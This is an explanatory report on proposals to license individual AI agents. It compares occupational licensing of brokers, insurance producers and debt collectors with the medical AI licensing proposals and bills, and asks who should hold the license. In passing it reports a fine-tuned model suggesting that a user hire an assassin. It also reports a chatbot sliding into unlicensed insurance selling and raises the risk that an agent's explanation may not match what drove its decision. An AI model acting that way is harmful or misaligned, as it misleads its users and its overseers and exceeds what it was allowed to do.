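# Licensing Individual AI Agents: What a License Would Cover, How It Would Be Revoked, and Whether Licensing Works

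## How occupational licenses work and what an AI agent is made of

An occupational license is government permission that a person must have to do a certain kind of work legally. In the United States, the states issue most of these licenses, including those for physicians, electricians, barbers and insurance agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages, opening files and making payments, with limited human direction. Companies have begun to give agents work that falls within or close to licensed occupations, such as answering an insurer's claims line. Some scholars, physicians and legislators now propose that an agent doing such work should need its own license, in addition to any held by the company running it.

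Licensing, certification and registration differ considerably in legal force, though everyday speech blurs them. A license is a legal requirement for doing certain work. Someone who sells insurance without one breaks the law, however good the advice. Certification is an organization's statement that someone has met a standard, and working without it is legal. Car mechanics can earn a badge by passing the exams of the National Institute for Automotive Service Excellence, but in most states they may repair brakes without it. Registration is entry on an official list, with little or no test of competence. Debt collectors in Minnesota, for example, register with a form, a background check and $10.

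Statutes don't always use these terms this way. Registration can be compulsory, as it is for those Minnesota collectors. It is then as binding as a license, but the state checks little before letting someone in. Stockbrokers "register", but they must pass exams first and can't work without registering, so they are in effect licensed.

### Brokers, insurance producers and adjusters

Brokers register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices brokerage firms under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to FINRA's *Registration* page, both the firm and the individuals who act for it need permission. The firm has to meet membership criteria and also register with the SEC and the states. The individuals, who include salespeople, supervisors, investment bankers and research analysts, have to pass qualification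 exams for their line of work, submit fingerprints and complete continuing education every year.

Under FINRA's *Registration Requirements*, only people whom a member firm employs or sponsors may register to do securities business, and the firm files each person's application. Anyone may take the introductory exam, but FINRA's *Registration, Exams and CE* explains that passing it does not entitle a person to do securities business. Some people register as principals, who manage and supervise the others. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and it can suspend or bar an individual.

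Insurance licensing works similarly, state by state. The statutory term for an insurance agent or broker is "producer", and most states base their definitions at least partly on the *Producer Licensing Model Act* (2005), a template from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate. Under the template, a person needs a license to "sell, solicit or negotiate" insurance. An individual applicant must be at least 18, have committed none of the listed disqualifying acts, and pass a written exam on the relevant kinds of insurance, a producer's duties and state law.

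In states that license companies to sell insurance, a company pays a fee and names one licensed producer who is responsible for its compliance. The company itself takes no exam, so the evidence of its competence is, in effect, that producer's exam. It must also keep a responsible producer to keep its license. NAIC's *Business Entities* (2026), a draft revision of a handbook chapter for regulators, recommends that when the responsible producer loses their license, the state warn the company that its license will go inactive unless it names a replacement.

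The state insurance commissioner can put a producer on probation, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the producer's license. The commissioner can also take away the firm's license over an individual's violation if a partner, officer or manager knew or should have known of it and the firm neither reported nor corrected it.

An unlicensed employee usually cannot work under the firm's license. A 2025 Insurance Journal survey of licensing practice reports six-figure fines in North Carolina for individuals who sold surplus lines insurance (specialty coverage from insurers the state has not licensed) while relying only on the firm's responsible producer. Virginia is more lenient about the same conduct, at least for people who already hold an ordinary property and casualty license.

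States also disagree about which acts require a license, and software now performs some of these acts easily. California requires a producer license to email a premium quote, and the email must include the license number. West Virginia requires a license to interview a customer in order to fill in an application. Texas requires a license to collect premiums, but New York does not.

Licensing is patchier for adjusters, who investigate and settle claims. About 18 states have no license for independent adjusters, who work for insurers under contract. In other states, a person or company that an insurer pays to investigate, negotiate or settle property, casualty or workers' compensation claims may need one. According to Insurance Journal, the usual threshold is "discretionary authority" over a claim, which includes deciding what to pay but not typing in a claimant's details. The rules apply based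 on where the loss happened or where the policyholder is, rather than where the adjuster is, which would make it easier for a regulator to apply the same test to software in a distant data center. The NAIC template exempts insurers' own claims employees from the producer license as long as they earn no commission, and states differ on whether these employees need an adjuster's license.

### Minnesota's debt collectors

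Debt collection has the least licensing of the four. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors found in *Reengineering Nonbank Supervision* (2020) that most states did not directly regulate the market at the time. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bars threats, harassment and deception in every state, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau enforce it.

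Minnesota regulates debt collectors under a statute, *Licensing and Registration* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), that separates the firm from the individual more cleanly than most. The collection agency needs a license, which costs $500 at first and then $400 a year. The state's commerce commissioner may investigate the agency's reputation, integrity, competence and net worth, as well as its managers.

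The agency, but not the individual collector, also posts a surety bond, which is a third party's guarantee to pay a set sum if the licensee causes certain losses. The wider chapter, *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025), sets the bond at $50,000, plus $5,000 for every $100,000, net of commissions, that the agency collected from Minnesota debtors the year before, up to a maximum bond of $100,000. An agency that collected $600,000 after commissions would need an $80,000 bond. The bond stops growing once net collections pass $1 million, so a very large agency posts the same bond as a mid-sized one.

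Each collector must still appear on the state's list. To add one, the agency that employs the collector fills in the form, pays the $10 and runs a background check, which covers national criminal records, every county where the applicant has lived in the past five years, and attorney licensing records. A felony or fraud conviction within five years disqualifies the applicant, as do recent lesser convictions for identity theft or financial crime, a civil judgment for failing to hand over a client's money, and the loss of a law license.

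There is no exam or required course, and nobody has to check whether the new collector knows what the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids. The agency verifies on the form only that the applicant has *confirmed* meeting the requirements. The collector may start making calls as soon as the agency submits the form, without waiting for an answer. The check covers the applicant's past and provides almost no information about skill.

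The list still has uses. The commissioner may act against both an agency and its collectors for the collectors' violations. An agency that fires someone over a violation of the chapter must tell the commissioner within ten days. Because the state has the person's name on file, it can notice if they turn up at another agency, which it could not do by licensing only the firm.

### The parts of an agent

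A regulator can list a human collector or adjuster as one person, but an AI agent is made of parts that different companies control.

One example is the AI Claim Assistant, a voice agent that Travelers, a large American insurer, launched in February 2026 to take calls from customers reporting damage to a car (Travelers, 2026). Travelers built it on models from OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), the assistant answers questions about the policy, gathers the details of the accident and submits the claim, and it expanded from eight states to the whole country within two months. Of the customers who use it, 85 to 90 percent complete their filing with it.

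In this example, OpenAI is the developer, the company that trains the underlying model, and Travelers is the operator, the company that configures and deploys the agent. The agent's *configuration* is the specific combination of parts listed below. The entries on the models and their connection to Travelers' claims systems and tools come from OpenAI's account. The other entries describe the usual arrangement when a company builds on a model it accesses over the internet.

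| Part | What it is | In a claims agent like this one | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds | The models that interpret the caller and produce the replies | OpenAI |
| System prompt | Standing instructions the model receives before any user speaks to it | What to ask after an accident, when to pass the call to a person | Travelers |
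| Tools | Functions the model can call | A link to the system that opens a claim | Travelers |
| Data sources | Records the agent can consult | The caller's policy and coverage | Travelers |
| Memory | What the agent retains during a call or between calls | The account of the accident so far | Mostly Travelers, within what OpenAI's service allows |
| Permissions | What the agent may do without a person's approval | Submitting the claim | Travelers |

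Travelers can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon without asking OpenAI. When OpenAI trains a new model or retires an old one, Travelers can choose among the versions on offer but can't inspect the weights to see what changed. Another company may be using the same weights to answer its phones, with a different prompt and different tools. So "this individual agent" can't sensibly mean the model. If a regulator wanted to license an individual agent, the configuration would be the closest thing to an individual.

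The operator also controls much of what a supervisor would want to watch. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that brokerage firms using agents consider how to monitor the agent's access to systems and data, where to put a person in the loop, how to track its actions, and how to restrict what it can do.

Even counting the agents can be awkward. Allianz, a German insurer, runs a system in Australia that handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled after storms. The system consists of seven agents that together check coverage, verify the weather, screen for fraud and calculate the payout, according to Coverager's *Allianz introduces agentic AI to speed up food spoilage claims*. A human adjuster makes the final payment decision, which is the step most likely to need a license under the American test of discretionary authority.

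### Why software cannot hold the license

No state could issue a producer license to the Travelers assistant today, however well it performed, because insurance statutes license a "person". The NAIC template defines a person as "an individual or a business entity", as does the statute in the Maine Legislature's *Definitions*. The Iowa rule in the Iowa Legislature's *Definitions* defines an individual as a private or natural person, meaning a human being. A business entity is a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Software, which a person owns or rents, is neither an individual nor a business entity.

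Minnesota's collection law has the same result for similar reasons. In the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Definitions* (2025), "person" covers individuals, partnerships, associations and corporations, and a "collector" is a person acting under an agency's authority.

The law firm Husch Blackwell tested the limits of these rules in *Insurance Conversations with a Robot*, an experiment it calls unscientific. When its lawyers asked a popular chatbot what car insurance a driver in Austin should get, it gave fairly generic shopping advice. When they told it to act as their personal insurance agent, it recommended a specific policy from a named insurer, estimated a premium of $75 to $110 a month and offered to walk them through the quote form. The firm writes that a generative AI platform cannot sell insurance under any state's code, but it leaves open whether this exchange already amounted to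 soliciting or negotiating, which would make the platform's owner an unlicensed agent. One transcript doesn't settle the legal question, but it shows that the chatbot needed little prompting to move from general advice to something that looks a lot like a producer's work.

FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) says that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology-neutral and still bind a member firm that uses generative AI. An agent therefore occupies roughly the position of an unlicensed assistant. According to Insurance Journal, brokerages train such assistants to stick to administrative work and pass anything else to a licensed colleague. An agent can be given the same instructions. But the state can fine an assistant who goes beyond administrative work, whereas if an agent does so, the state can fine only the companies and people around it. *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory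 Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, from the law firm Snell & Wilmer, warns of a related risk for brokers, that an automated system may carry out steps that a registered person would have had to supervise or document. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have pressed the SEC's chairman on who answers for agents at retail brokerages and on the accountability of AI developers.

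A legislature can rewrite a definition, so the present wording doesn't decide what the law ought to be. If a Minnesota agency replaces forty collectors with one AI calling agent, it keeps its license and bond and stays answerable for what happens on the calls. On a plain reading of the statute, however, it registers nobody in the collectors' place, so the state's list gets shorter. Should AI agents have to be registered at that second level, as only people are today?

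## The proposals to license AI agents

Economists, physicians and state legislators have each proposed some form of license for AI agents. They disagree about whether the license should apply to an AI system, a system working in one particular clinic, or the company that runs the system. Nearly all the detailed work concerns medicine.

### The economic argument

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, makes the most general case for licensing AI agents. The chapter discusses licensing in one paragraph, but much of the rest leads up to it.

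The argument starts with employment contracts, which are always incomplete because an employer can't write down everything a job involves. Shared norms and the value of continuing the relationship fill many of the gaps. A developer who trains an AI agent has a similar problem. The goal set in training can't specify the right behavior in every situation, so nobody can be sure what the agent ends up optimizing. Hadfield and Koh mention a language model that was fine-tuned (trained further on narrow material) to write insecure code and then also suggested that a user with marital troubles try hiring an assassin. Someone buying code would be unlikely to think of prohibiting such advice in the contract.

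The injured party can usually sue when a contract fails, but Hadfield and Koh doubt that existing liability law will work well for AI agents. Courts seldom hold people liable for harms they could neither foresee nor prevent. People are also liable for what someone does on their behalf only if the act was within the authority they gave or appeared to give. Users are likely to give agents increasingly broad instructions, such as "go make $1 million", and it is unclear how well they will be able to control what the agents do next.

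If contracts and lawsuits can't control how AI agents behave, governments may want to set standards before the agents reach the market. Hadfield and Koh suggest that "a digital analog of occupational licensing may be necessary for market efficiency." Agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure would need specialized training and fine-tuning. Developers might also have to confine them to approved platforms, where others could monitor them.

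This is closer to requiring a medical degree than to requiring an exam, because it governs how the developer builds the agent. A regulator writing such a rule would need to know which training methods produce reliable agents, and the same chapter stresses how little anyone knows about agents' behavior. An exam can be designed without that knowledge, though it tests only a sample of what the agent does.

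Hadfield and Koh treat registration separately. A state could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company, who would be responsible for everything it does. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person with its own assets, which a court could seize. They also ask how long an agent's bad record should be kept. A lasting record warns future customers, but it can also send too much business to the few agents with long, favorable histories.

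Hadfield and Koh's paragraph on licensing is a conjecture. They offer no model that compares licensing with the alternatives, and they think new liability rules will probably be needed too. Their argument gives a good reason to check some agents before deployment, but it doesn't show that the check should be a license rather than, say, voluntary certification.

### Licensing AI like a physician

In November 2025, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a more detailed proposal by physicians and health-policy researchers Eric Bressman, Carmel Shachar, Ariel Stern and Ateev Mehrotra to license generative AI much as states license clinicians. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes their reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device, an approach that works best when one manufacturer makes a tool for one narrow task, such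 as classifying lung lesions. A generative AI product can do many tasks. One company may have built the underlying model, another fine-tuned it and others added plug-ins, with no clear rule about who is responsible for the result.

Bressman and his co-authors compare the present worries about AI with those of the late 19th century, when patients faced quack remedies and doctors with very uneven training. They would take an AI system through the stages of a clinician's career:

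1. The system passes "AI national board examinations", which test it on a set list of competencies.
2. It completes a "residency", a supervised pilot at a health system with national accreditation for this purpose.
3. It receives a license that lists its approved functions, such as interpreting images, along with the patients it may serve and how independently it may act.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions the system may perform there, much as hospitals now decide which procedures a surgeon may do.
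5. Every year the system retakes updated tests for each competency, and a board reviews its clinical results.

The license would thus limit what the system could do, and a hospital could set tighter limits. If the system fell below the hospital's own thresholds, the hospital could withdraw a function or switch the system off without waiting for a regulator.

"Digital boards" would handle complaints. They could put a system on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke its license. They would also keep a public database of the models they had disciplined. Ideally, a new federal board would oversee all this. Failing that, the FDA could do the initial assessment and state medical boards could handle discipline, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states.

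The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under restricted licenses and for riskier functions. Liability would shift to the developer as a system gained more autonomy, so some developers might prefer to keep a restricted license even for a system that could safely do more.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the approach in *JAMA* in April 2026 and applied it to agents that plan and carry out clinical work without human supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman argued that the shortage of doctors makes such agents necessary. He said AI that helps doctors work faster can add only limited capacity, because there are too few doctors and heavier patient loads worsen burnout, so adding more requires agents that do some of the work alone.

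Bergman's example is an AI model providing primary care at a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. The model would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. A human doctor only has to pass, so the model would need a higher exam score. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases.

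If the agent did well enough, it would get a license for a defined range of tasks in that setting. It might take patients' histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician to prescribe, and it would hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope. The license would last one or two years.

Bergman's proposal differs from Bressman's mainly in limiting each approval to one setting. His reason is that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning that the danger depends on where and how people use a model as well as on the model itself. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, to show that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results with another hospital's patients. A company with the same agent in thirty clinics would presumably need thirty approvals under Bergman's plan, but only one license under Bressman's, as long as each clinic was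 willing to use the agent. Bergman's plan would catch more local failures but cost more, and the expense could be hardest on the small rural clinics it is meant to help.

Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by fees from developers. Several interested groups would set the benchmarks together, drawing on the bodies that accredit residencies and hospitals. The federal decision on competence would bind the states, which would still be responsible for scope of practice, supervision and enforcement. Bergman advises states not to judge clinical competence themselves. Bressman is more open to state experiments, but warns states against "letting model developers set the terms."

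### Bills in Congress and the states

In Congress, Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. Federal law generally requires that a prescription drug be prescribed by a practitioner with legal authority to prescribe it. The bill would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if a state had authorized it to prescribe that drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorized the system. The bill comes closer than any other described here to treating the software itself as the professional. But it creates no exam, renewal process or disciplinary board, and it would have no practical effect until a state passed its own law.

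The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, has written a model for such a state law. *The AI Medical Services Act* (January 2026) would create a new kind of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider" (AAASP).

Cicero argues that patients will use medical AI whatever legislators do, so the practical choice is whether they use it inside or outside the regulated health system. It adds that delay would prolong the harm from shortages and long waits. It also argues that companies cannot get reimbursed without a license, so they charge patients directly or sell their software to existing providers. A later summary, Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act*, promises that AI acting like a doctor will be "licensed, insured, and regulated like a doctor" and presents the license as a way for a state to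 attract AI companies.

Legislators in Iowa and Idaho introduced versions in March 2026. Iowa's bill appears in BillTrack50's *HSB766* (2026), dated March 18, and Idaho's in its *H0945* (2026), dated March 25. The last action listed for Idaho's bill is a House Business Committee meeting on March 27. Neither bill passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article in Azra Bihorac's newsletter on medical AI.

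The *Clinical AI Services Act*, from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), is the fullest version outside Cicero's own publications. ALEC is a network of state legislators that writes model bills for its members to introduce in their states. It posts members' drafts before its task forces debate and vote on them, and a draft becomes official policy only if the legislators on its board give final approval. ALEC still labeled the act a draft in June 2026 and does not appear to have announced a vote since.

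Under Cicero's January bill, an independent board of eleven would have granted and revoked licenses. In ALEC's draft, a board of nine only advises, and the director of the state's licensing division decides. The ALEC draft requires every licensee to meet performance benchmarks, whereas the January bill required this only for the highest level of autonomy and for leaving the trial period. The ALEC draft is looser on conflicts of interest. If the AI recommended a pharmacy affiliated with its operator, the January bill required the company to disclose the link and, where possible, offer two unaffiliated alternatives. The ALEC draft requires only the disclosure.

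Version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), followed on August 17 and matches much of the ALEC draft word for word. Version 2.1 came out on September 25.

### How the ALEC license would work

Whether a company needs the license depends on how independently its AI acts and how urgent the patient's condition is. ALEC labels the levels L0 to L3. The examples in this table do not come from the draft.

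| Level | What the AI does | When the company needs a license | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Gives information, or does other work that the draft exempts | Never, but it may apply voluntarily, for instance to bill separately | An app that suggests routine screenings |
| L1 | Advises on critical or time-sensitive conditions | When the advice takes the place of independent clinical judgment | A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain what to do |
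| L2 | Acts under a licensed clinician who can intervene | For any treatment beyond prevention, and for prevention if it orders drugs, tests or devices | An agent that adjusts blood pressure medication while a nurse practitioner can step in |
| L3 | Acts without human supervision of each case | Always | An agent that diagnoses an infection and prescribes an antibiotic |

At L2 and L3 the AI could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. Each license also has a class. Class A is for services that don't rely on FDA clearance, Class B for those that do, and Class C for therapy, coaching or monitoring without diagnosis. An AI prescriber with a Class A license under the state bill would qualify as a practitioner under the federal Healthy Technology Act only if it also obtained FDA authorization.

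Much of the application concerns the company itself. The company must carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, and the draft gives $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total as an example. It must also post a surety bond of at least $50,000, the minimum Minnesota sets for debt collection agencies. It names an official responsible for compliance and, at L2 and L3, a physician as medical director. Both undergo criminal background checks, as does anyone who owns 10 percent or more of the company. The company must also file a plan for closing down.

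The insurance may matter more than the bond, because one fault in an AI system can injure many patients. If a dosing error caused thirty patients $200,000 in losses each, the $6 million total would be twice the example policy's limit. The draft does require the state to consider the number of patients when judging whether coverage is adequate, a provision missing from Cicero's January bill.

The division director has 30 days to decide whether an application is complete and then 90 days to grant or deny the license, or 120 if the company's data collection needs a full research-ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license once its responsible official swears that it meets the minimum requirements.

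Suppose a company applies on January 1 and hears nothing. Its application counts as complete on January 31, and on May 1 the company can start treating patients based on its own sworn statement. The automatic license lasts until the director makes a final decision or for 90 days, whichever comes first, so it would expire by July 30. In that time, an L3 agent could treat many patients before any official has looked at its test results. The deadline would stop a regulator from blocking an application by ignoring it, but an understaffed office would end up letting companies operate by default.

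A new licensee normally starts with a provisional license and spends at least two years in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial period under closer supervision, though the director can shorten this for a company that clearly meets the benchmarks. The director may limit the service to certain counties or conditions, cap the number of patients, or require a physician to review a set number of cases first. To get a full license, the company must show that its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty.

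The limits on geography and patient numbers are easy to get around. The company could exceed them to treat anyone in a high-need group, with the patient's informed consent and a physician's referral or attestation. These groups include people who have several chronic conditions, live in areas short of health professionals, or can't see a suitable clinician soon enough. In a rural state, they could make up a large share of the population. Limits on which conditions the AI may treat would still apply.

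During the trial period, the draft would also cap damages for pain and suffering and other non-economic harm at an amount set by each state. The cap would not apply to gross negligence, reckless disregard or willful misconduct.

The director, acting alone, could restrict one company's provisional license. A general rule that materially narrowed what licensees may do, or made it materially harder to enter the market, would need six of the advisory board's nine votes. The director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and prove that no less restrictive rule would address it. These requirements would also apply to benchmarks, so a demanding new safety test might need six votes to take effect.

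The governor appoints all nine members and can remove them at any time. Four are licensed health care providers, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as AI, health technology, ethics or patient safety. Adding a restriction requires a supermajority that any four members can block, so the four experts could stop one even if all the providers and the public member supported it. Loosening a rule does not require a supermajority.

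The draft's stated purpose is to protect public health rather than "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions." It is reasonable to worry that a board made up of a new competitor's rivals would protect those rivals' interests. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the damages cap and the two-thirds rule serve the economic interests of AI companies.

### The company holds the license

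An AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider is an organization, not an AI. The ALEC draft defines it as "a corporate or legal entity" with a license to operate clinical AI services, and the Iowa bill uses the same phrase.

Other parts of the draft make sense only on that reading. Many states prohibit companies from practicing medicine, and the draft waives any such prohibition so that an AAASP can hold its license and bill for its services. The insurance, the bond and the ownership checks apply to a business too.

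The licensee may perform only acts consistent with the specifications and intended use it submitted for the model, and the director can suspend the license if the AI's performance declines. The license corresponds to the agency level of Minnesota's collection law rather than the individual collector level, although the state would also test the software.

Before treatment at L3, the company must get patients to acknowledge that they are receiving care from "an Autonomous AI Provider licensed by" the state, and the notice adds that the provider "is an artificial intelligence system." A patient could easily conclude that the state had licensed the software itself, roughly as it licenses a doctor. The draft's notice should probably name the company, since an injured patient would sue the company.

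The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects licensing AI as a physician in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. But it still uses the word "licensure" for something narrower. According to Nonalgorithmic, a framework the AMA published in October 2026 defines this as permission for an AI system to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine." The AMA's license therefore applies more directly to the AI system than Cicero's does, even though Cicero's bill refers to AI providers and the AMA objects to them.

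Utah may regulate the same agents without creating a new license. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reports that AI assists with prescription renewals in an existing state pilot, though a licensed practitioner still authorized every request as of November 2026. A draft bill that Utah's AI office posted that month would require a temporary agreement with the state before clinical AI could act without a clinician first reviewing its output. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that patients could sue whoever controls such a system for malpractice, as they could a health care provider. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure the system or turn it off, and no agreement could waive their malpractice liability.

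Utah's draft is also stricter about human supervision. It does not count an arrangement as "meaningful review" if the AI's decision takes effect unless a clinician stops it. ALEC's L2 requires only that the supervising clinician be able to intervene, so an agent could count as supervised under ALEC's draft but lack meaningful review under Utah's.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | License holder | Thing examined | Scope | Renewal | Discipline |
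|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Koh | The AI agent, apparently | How the developer trained and tested it | A field, such as law or finance | Left open | Left open |
| Bressman and co-authors | The AI system | Exam results, then a supervised pilot | Listed functions, patients and degree of autonomy; hospitals may allow less | Yearly retesting | Digital boards can order probation, patches, suspension or revocation |
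| Bergman and co-authors | The AI system in one setting | Exam scores at or above the human median, then supervised cases | Defined tasks in that setting | Every one or two years | Ongoing monitoring; states keep enforcement |
| Healthy Technology Act | The AI system, if a state authorizes it | Whatever the FDA and the state require | Prescribing drugs | None in the bill | None in the bill |
| Cicero's January 2026 bill | The company | The company's finances and personnel; the AI's performance at L3 or before a full license | License class and autonomy level | Set by the board's rules; yearly performance reports | An independent board can fine, suspend or revoke |
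| ALEC draft | The company | The company's finances and personnel; the AI's performance at every level | License class and autonomy level | Set by the director's rules; yearly performance reports | The division director can fine, suspend or revoke |

### Brokers, adjusters and collectors

No one appears to have published a similarly detailed proposal for licensing AI agents that work as brokers, insurance adjusters or debt collectors. Hadfield and Koh name finance as a field where agents might need licenses, but they don't design a license for it. FINRA's suggestions on monitoring agents apply to brokerage firms that already have permission to operate. The ALEC draft generally excludes software that only processes claims or bills, so it would not cover an ordinary claims agent even at a health insurer.

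One likely reason is that medical AI companies have more to gain from a new license, which would let them prescribe, bill insurers and avoid the prohibitions on corporate medicine. Travelers needed no new kind of license for its claims agent, and a Minnesota collection agency probably wouldn't either, so neither has much reason to lobby for an exam.

Selling insurance, by contrast, requires a license. A company that wanted its AI agent to recommend a policy and close the sale would have much the same motive as Cicero's medical companies. It might find the ALEC draft easy to adapt, since insurance law already licenses companies that name a responsible person.

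## Choosing who holds the license

The ALEC draft licenses a company, whereas Bressman and his co-authors would license the AI system. A legislature could also license a human professional who answers for the agent, or the developer of the underlying model. The choice matters most when something goes wrong, because it determines whom the regulator can punish, and the license holder may not be able to correct the fault.

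Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent settle water damage claims under policies that cover burst pipes but not slow leaks. Over a month, the agent mistakes 400 burst pipes for slow leaks and denies the claims. At $5,000 per claim, customers go without $2 million they were owed. The insurer may have put a misleading line in the system prompt. The developer may have released a new version of the model that reads plumbers' reports less accurately. Or an adjuster assigned to check the denials may have approved them without reading them.

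### The agent itself

If the agent held the license, the state would be licensing whatever did the work. A hospital or policyholder could look the agent up, see which tasks the state had approved and read its disciplinary record, as people can with a doctor. A single record could also help the regulator connect faults that it might miss if each company held its own license. If thirty insurers used the same agent and it began misreading plumbers' reports at one of them, the regulator could warn the other twenty-nine or stop the agent everywhere.

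The agent, however, would have nothing to lose. A doctor who loses a license loses a career, and other doctors take more care because it could happen to them. Revoking an agent's license would stop it from working, which may be the most urgent need, but only the people and companies behind it would feel the loss. Nonalgorithmic points out that a physician's license binds a person whom the state can examine, discipline and ask to explain a choice. An agent can also produce an explanation, but it may not match what led to the decision.

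States already identify individual cars with license plates and test them in safety inspections, but the owner pays the fines. A state could likewise test and list each agent while making a company or a person the legal holder of the license. This would keep most of the advantages of licensing the agent without rewriting the legal definition of a "person".

### A product sold for profit

Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, objects to treating medical agents as clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) describes his six principles for overseeing these agents, which he published in *JAMA Health Forum* in September 2026. In two of them, he responds directly to the licensing proposals. He writes that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit", and that it can affect the health of more people in one day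 than any licensed clinician can.

Doctors also earn money from treating people, and some recommend procedures that patients don't need, which weakens the point about profit. But a company selling an agent has a marketing department and can adjust the agent to bring in more revenue from every patient at once. Sharfstein therefore wants someone independent to check the promotional claims. A licensing exam would do this only if it tested what the company advertised.

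His point about scale is stronger. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and makes a serious mistake with one in a thousand makes one every 50 working days. An agent with the same error rate that sees 50,000 patients a day makes 50 a day. If a disciplinary board took six months to act on the first complaint, the agent would have made about 9,000 serious mistakes by then. Medical boards rely heavily on complaints, and a system that is tolerable for individual doctors could be far too slow for an agent. But a company can correct an agent's mistake for every patient at once, which nobody can do with doctors.

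Supporters of licensing can reply with Bergman's argument that the danger depends on deployment. He made this argument to Penn LDI before Sharfstein's article appeared, while criticizing a White House plan to review powerful models before their release. His own plan would partly answer the worry about scale, because each license would cover one setting and start with a set number of patients. It would do less about the worry over profit, because the office that granted the licenses would depend on fees from developers, as parts of the FDA do now.

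Sharfstein accepts much of Bergman's point about deployment. He gives the example of an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication. Patients may have good reason to trust it when their own physician recommends it, but the same software may be riskier when a company offers it to anyone who signs up. Sharfstein wants clinicians and their professional organizations to work with developers to decide which patients an agent serves, how it relates to human clinicians and how much access patients have. Bergman would write similar limits into a license. They still disagree about whether exams, a residency and a disciplinary board are good ways to set and enforce those limits on a commercial product.

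Sharfstein also gives the example of a counseling agent, which may help someone who uses it in moderation but harm someone who talks to it for more than 12 hours a day. Nonalgorithmic argues that a clinician can tell these cases apart but software can't. That seems wrong, at least about the hours, which a program can count more reliably than a therapist who sees the patient once a week. A clinician adds judgment about whether the patient is getting worse, and the authority to tell the patient to stop even if the company would prefer otherwise.

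If an agent is a product, the obvious candidates to hold its license are the companies that deploy it and make it.

### The operator

The operator controls most of the agent's configuration, and it has customers, revenue and usually insurance. In the water damage example, only the insurer could turn off the agent the same day and also reopen and pay the 400 claims.

Existing law mostly takes this approach. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) says, "Instead of regulating code, we regulate the service." FINRA doesn't plan its supervision around a separate license for agents either. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes six kinds of agents that brokerage firms have begun to explore, including some that generate trading strategies and carry out the trades, but adds no requirements for these agents. If a firm's agent placed trades that a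 customer never authorized, the firm would answer to FINRA under the rules that already govern its business.

Ruppert also explains why those rules may be hard to apply to agents, which lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than ordinary supervision requires. When an agent reasons through many steps, the firm may struggle to trace how it reached a result. FINRA can hold the firm responsible anyway, but the firm's compliance officer still needs a way to notice the problem before a customer complains.

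California officials have taken a similar position across many occupations. Rohit Chopra, who heads the state's Business and Consumer Services Agency, said in November 2026 that licensing requirements in fields such as medicine and banking still apply when a business uses AI. "There is no AI exception," he said, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. The agency had announced in August that it would examine whether companies were using new technology to provide medical or other professional services without the required licenses. Chopra said the agency was considering going to court, but the EconoTimes article names no company or specific violation.

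Chopra's position is harder on AI companies than FINRA's. A brokerage firm already has permission to do securities business and can add an agent to that business. A software company that offers medical diagnoses may have no license, and its software can't get one. If there is no exception for AI, the company must put a licensed professional in charge of the diagnosis or stop offering diagnoses.

The operator also has duties that nobody else is well placed to perform. A developer that sells to hundreds of hospitals usually doesn't see what happens to their patients. Bergman told Penn LDI that under his proposal the institution using an agent would carry "real responsibility". He advises health systems to set up an oversight group now to control how they acquire, test, monitor and retire AI tools. They should measure results among their own patients and need procedures for passing urgent cases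 to a person and reporting harm.

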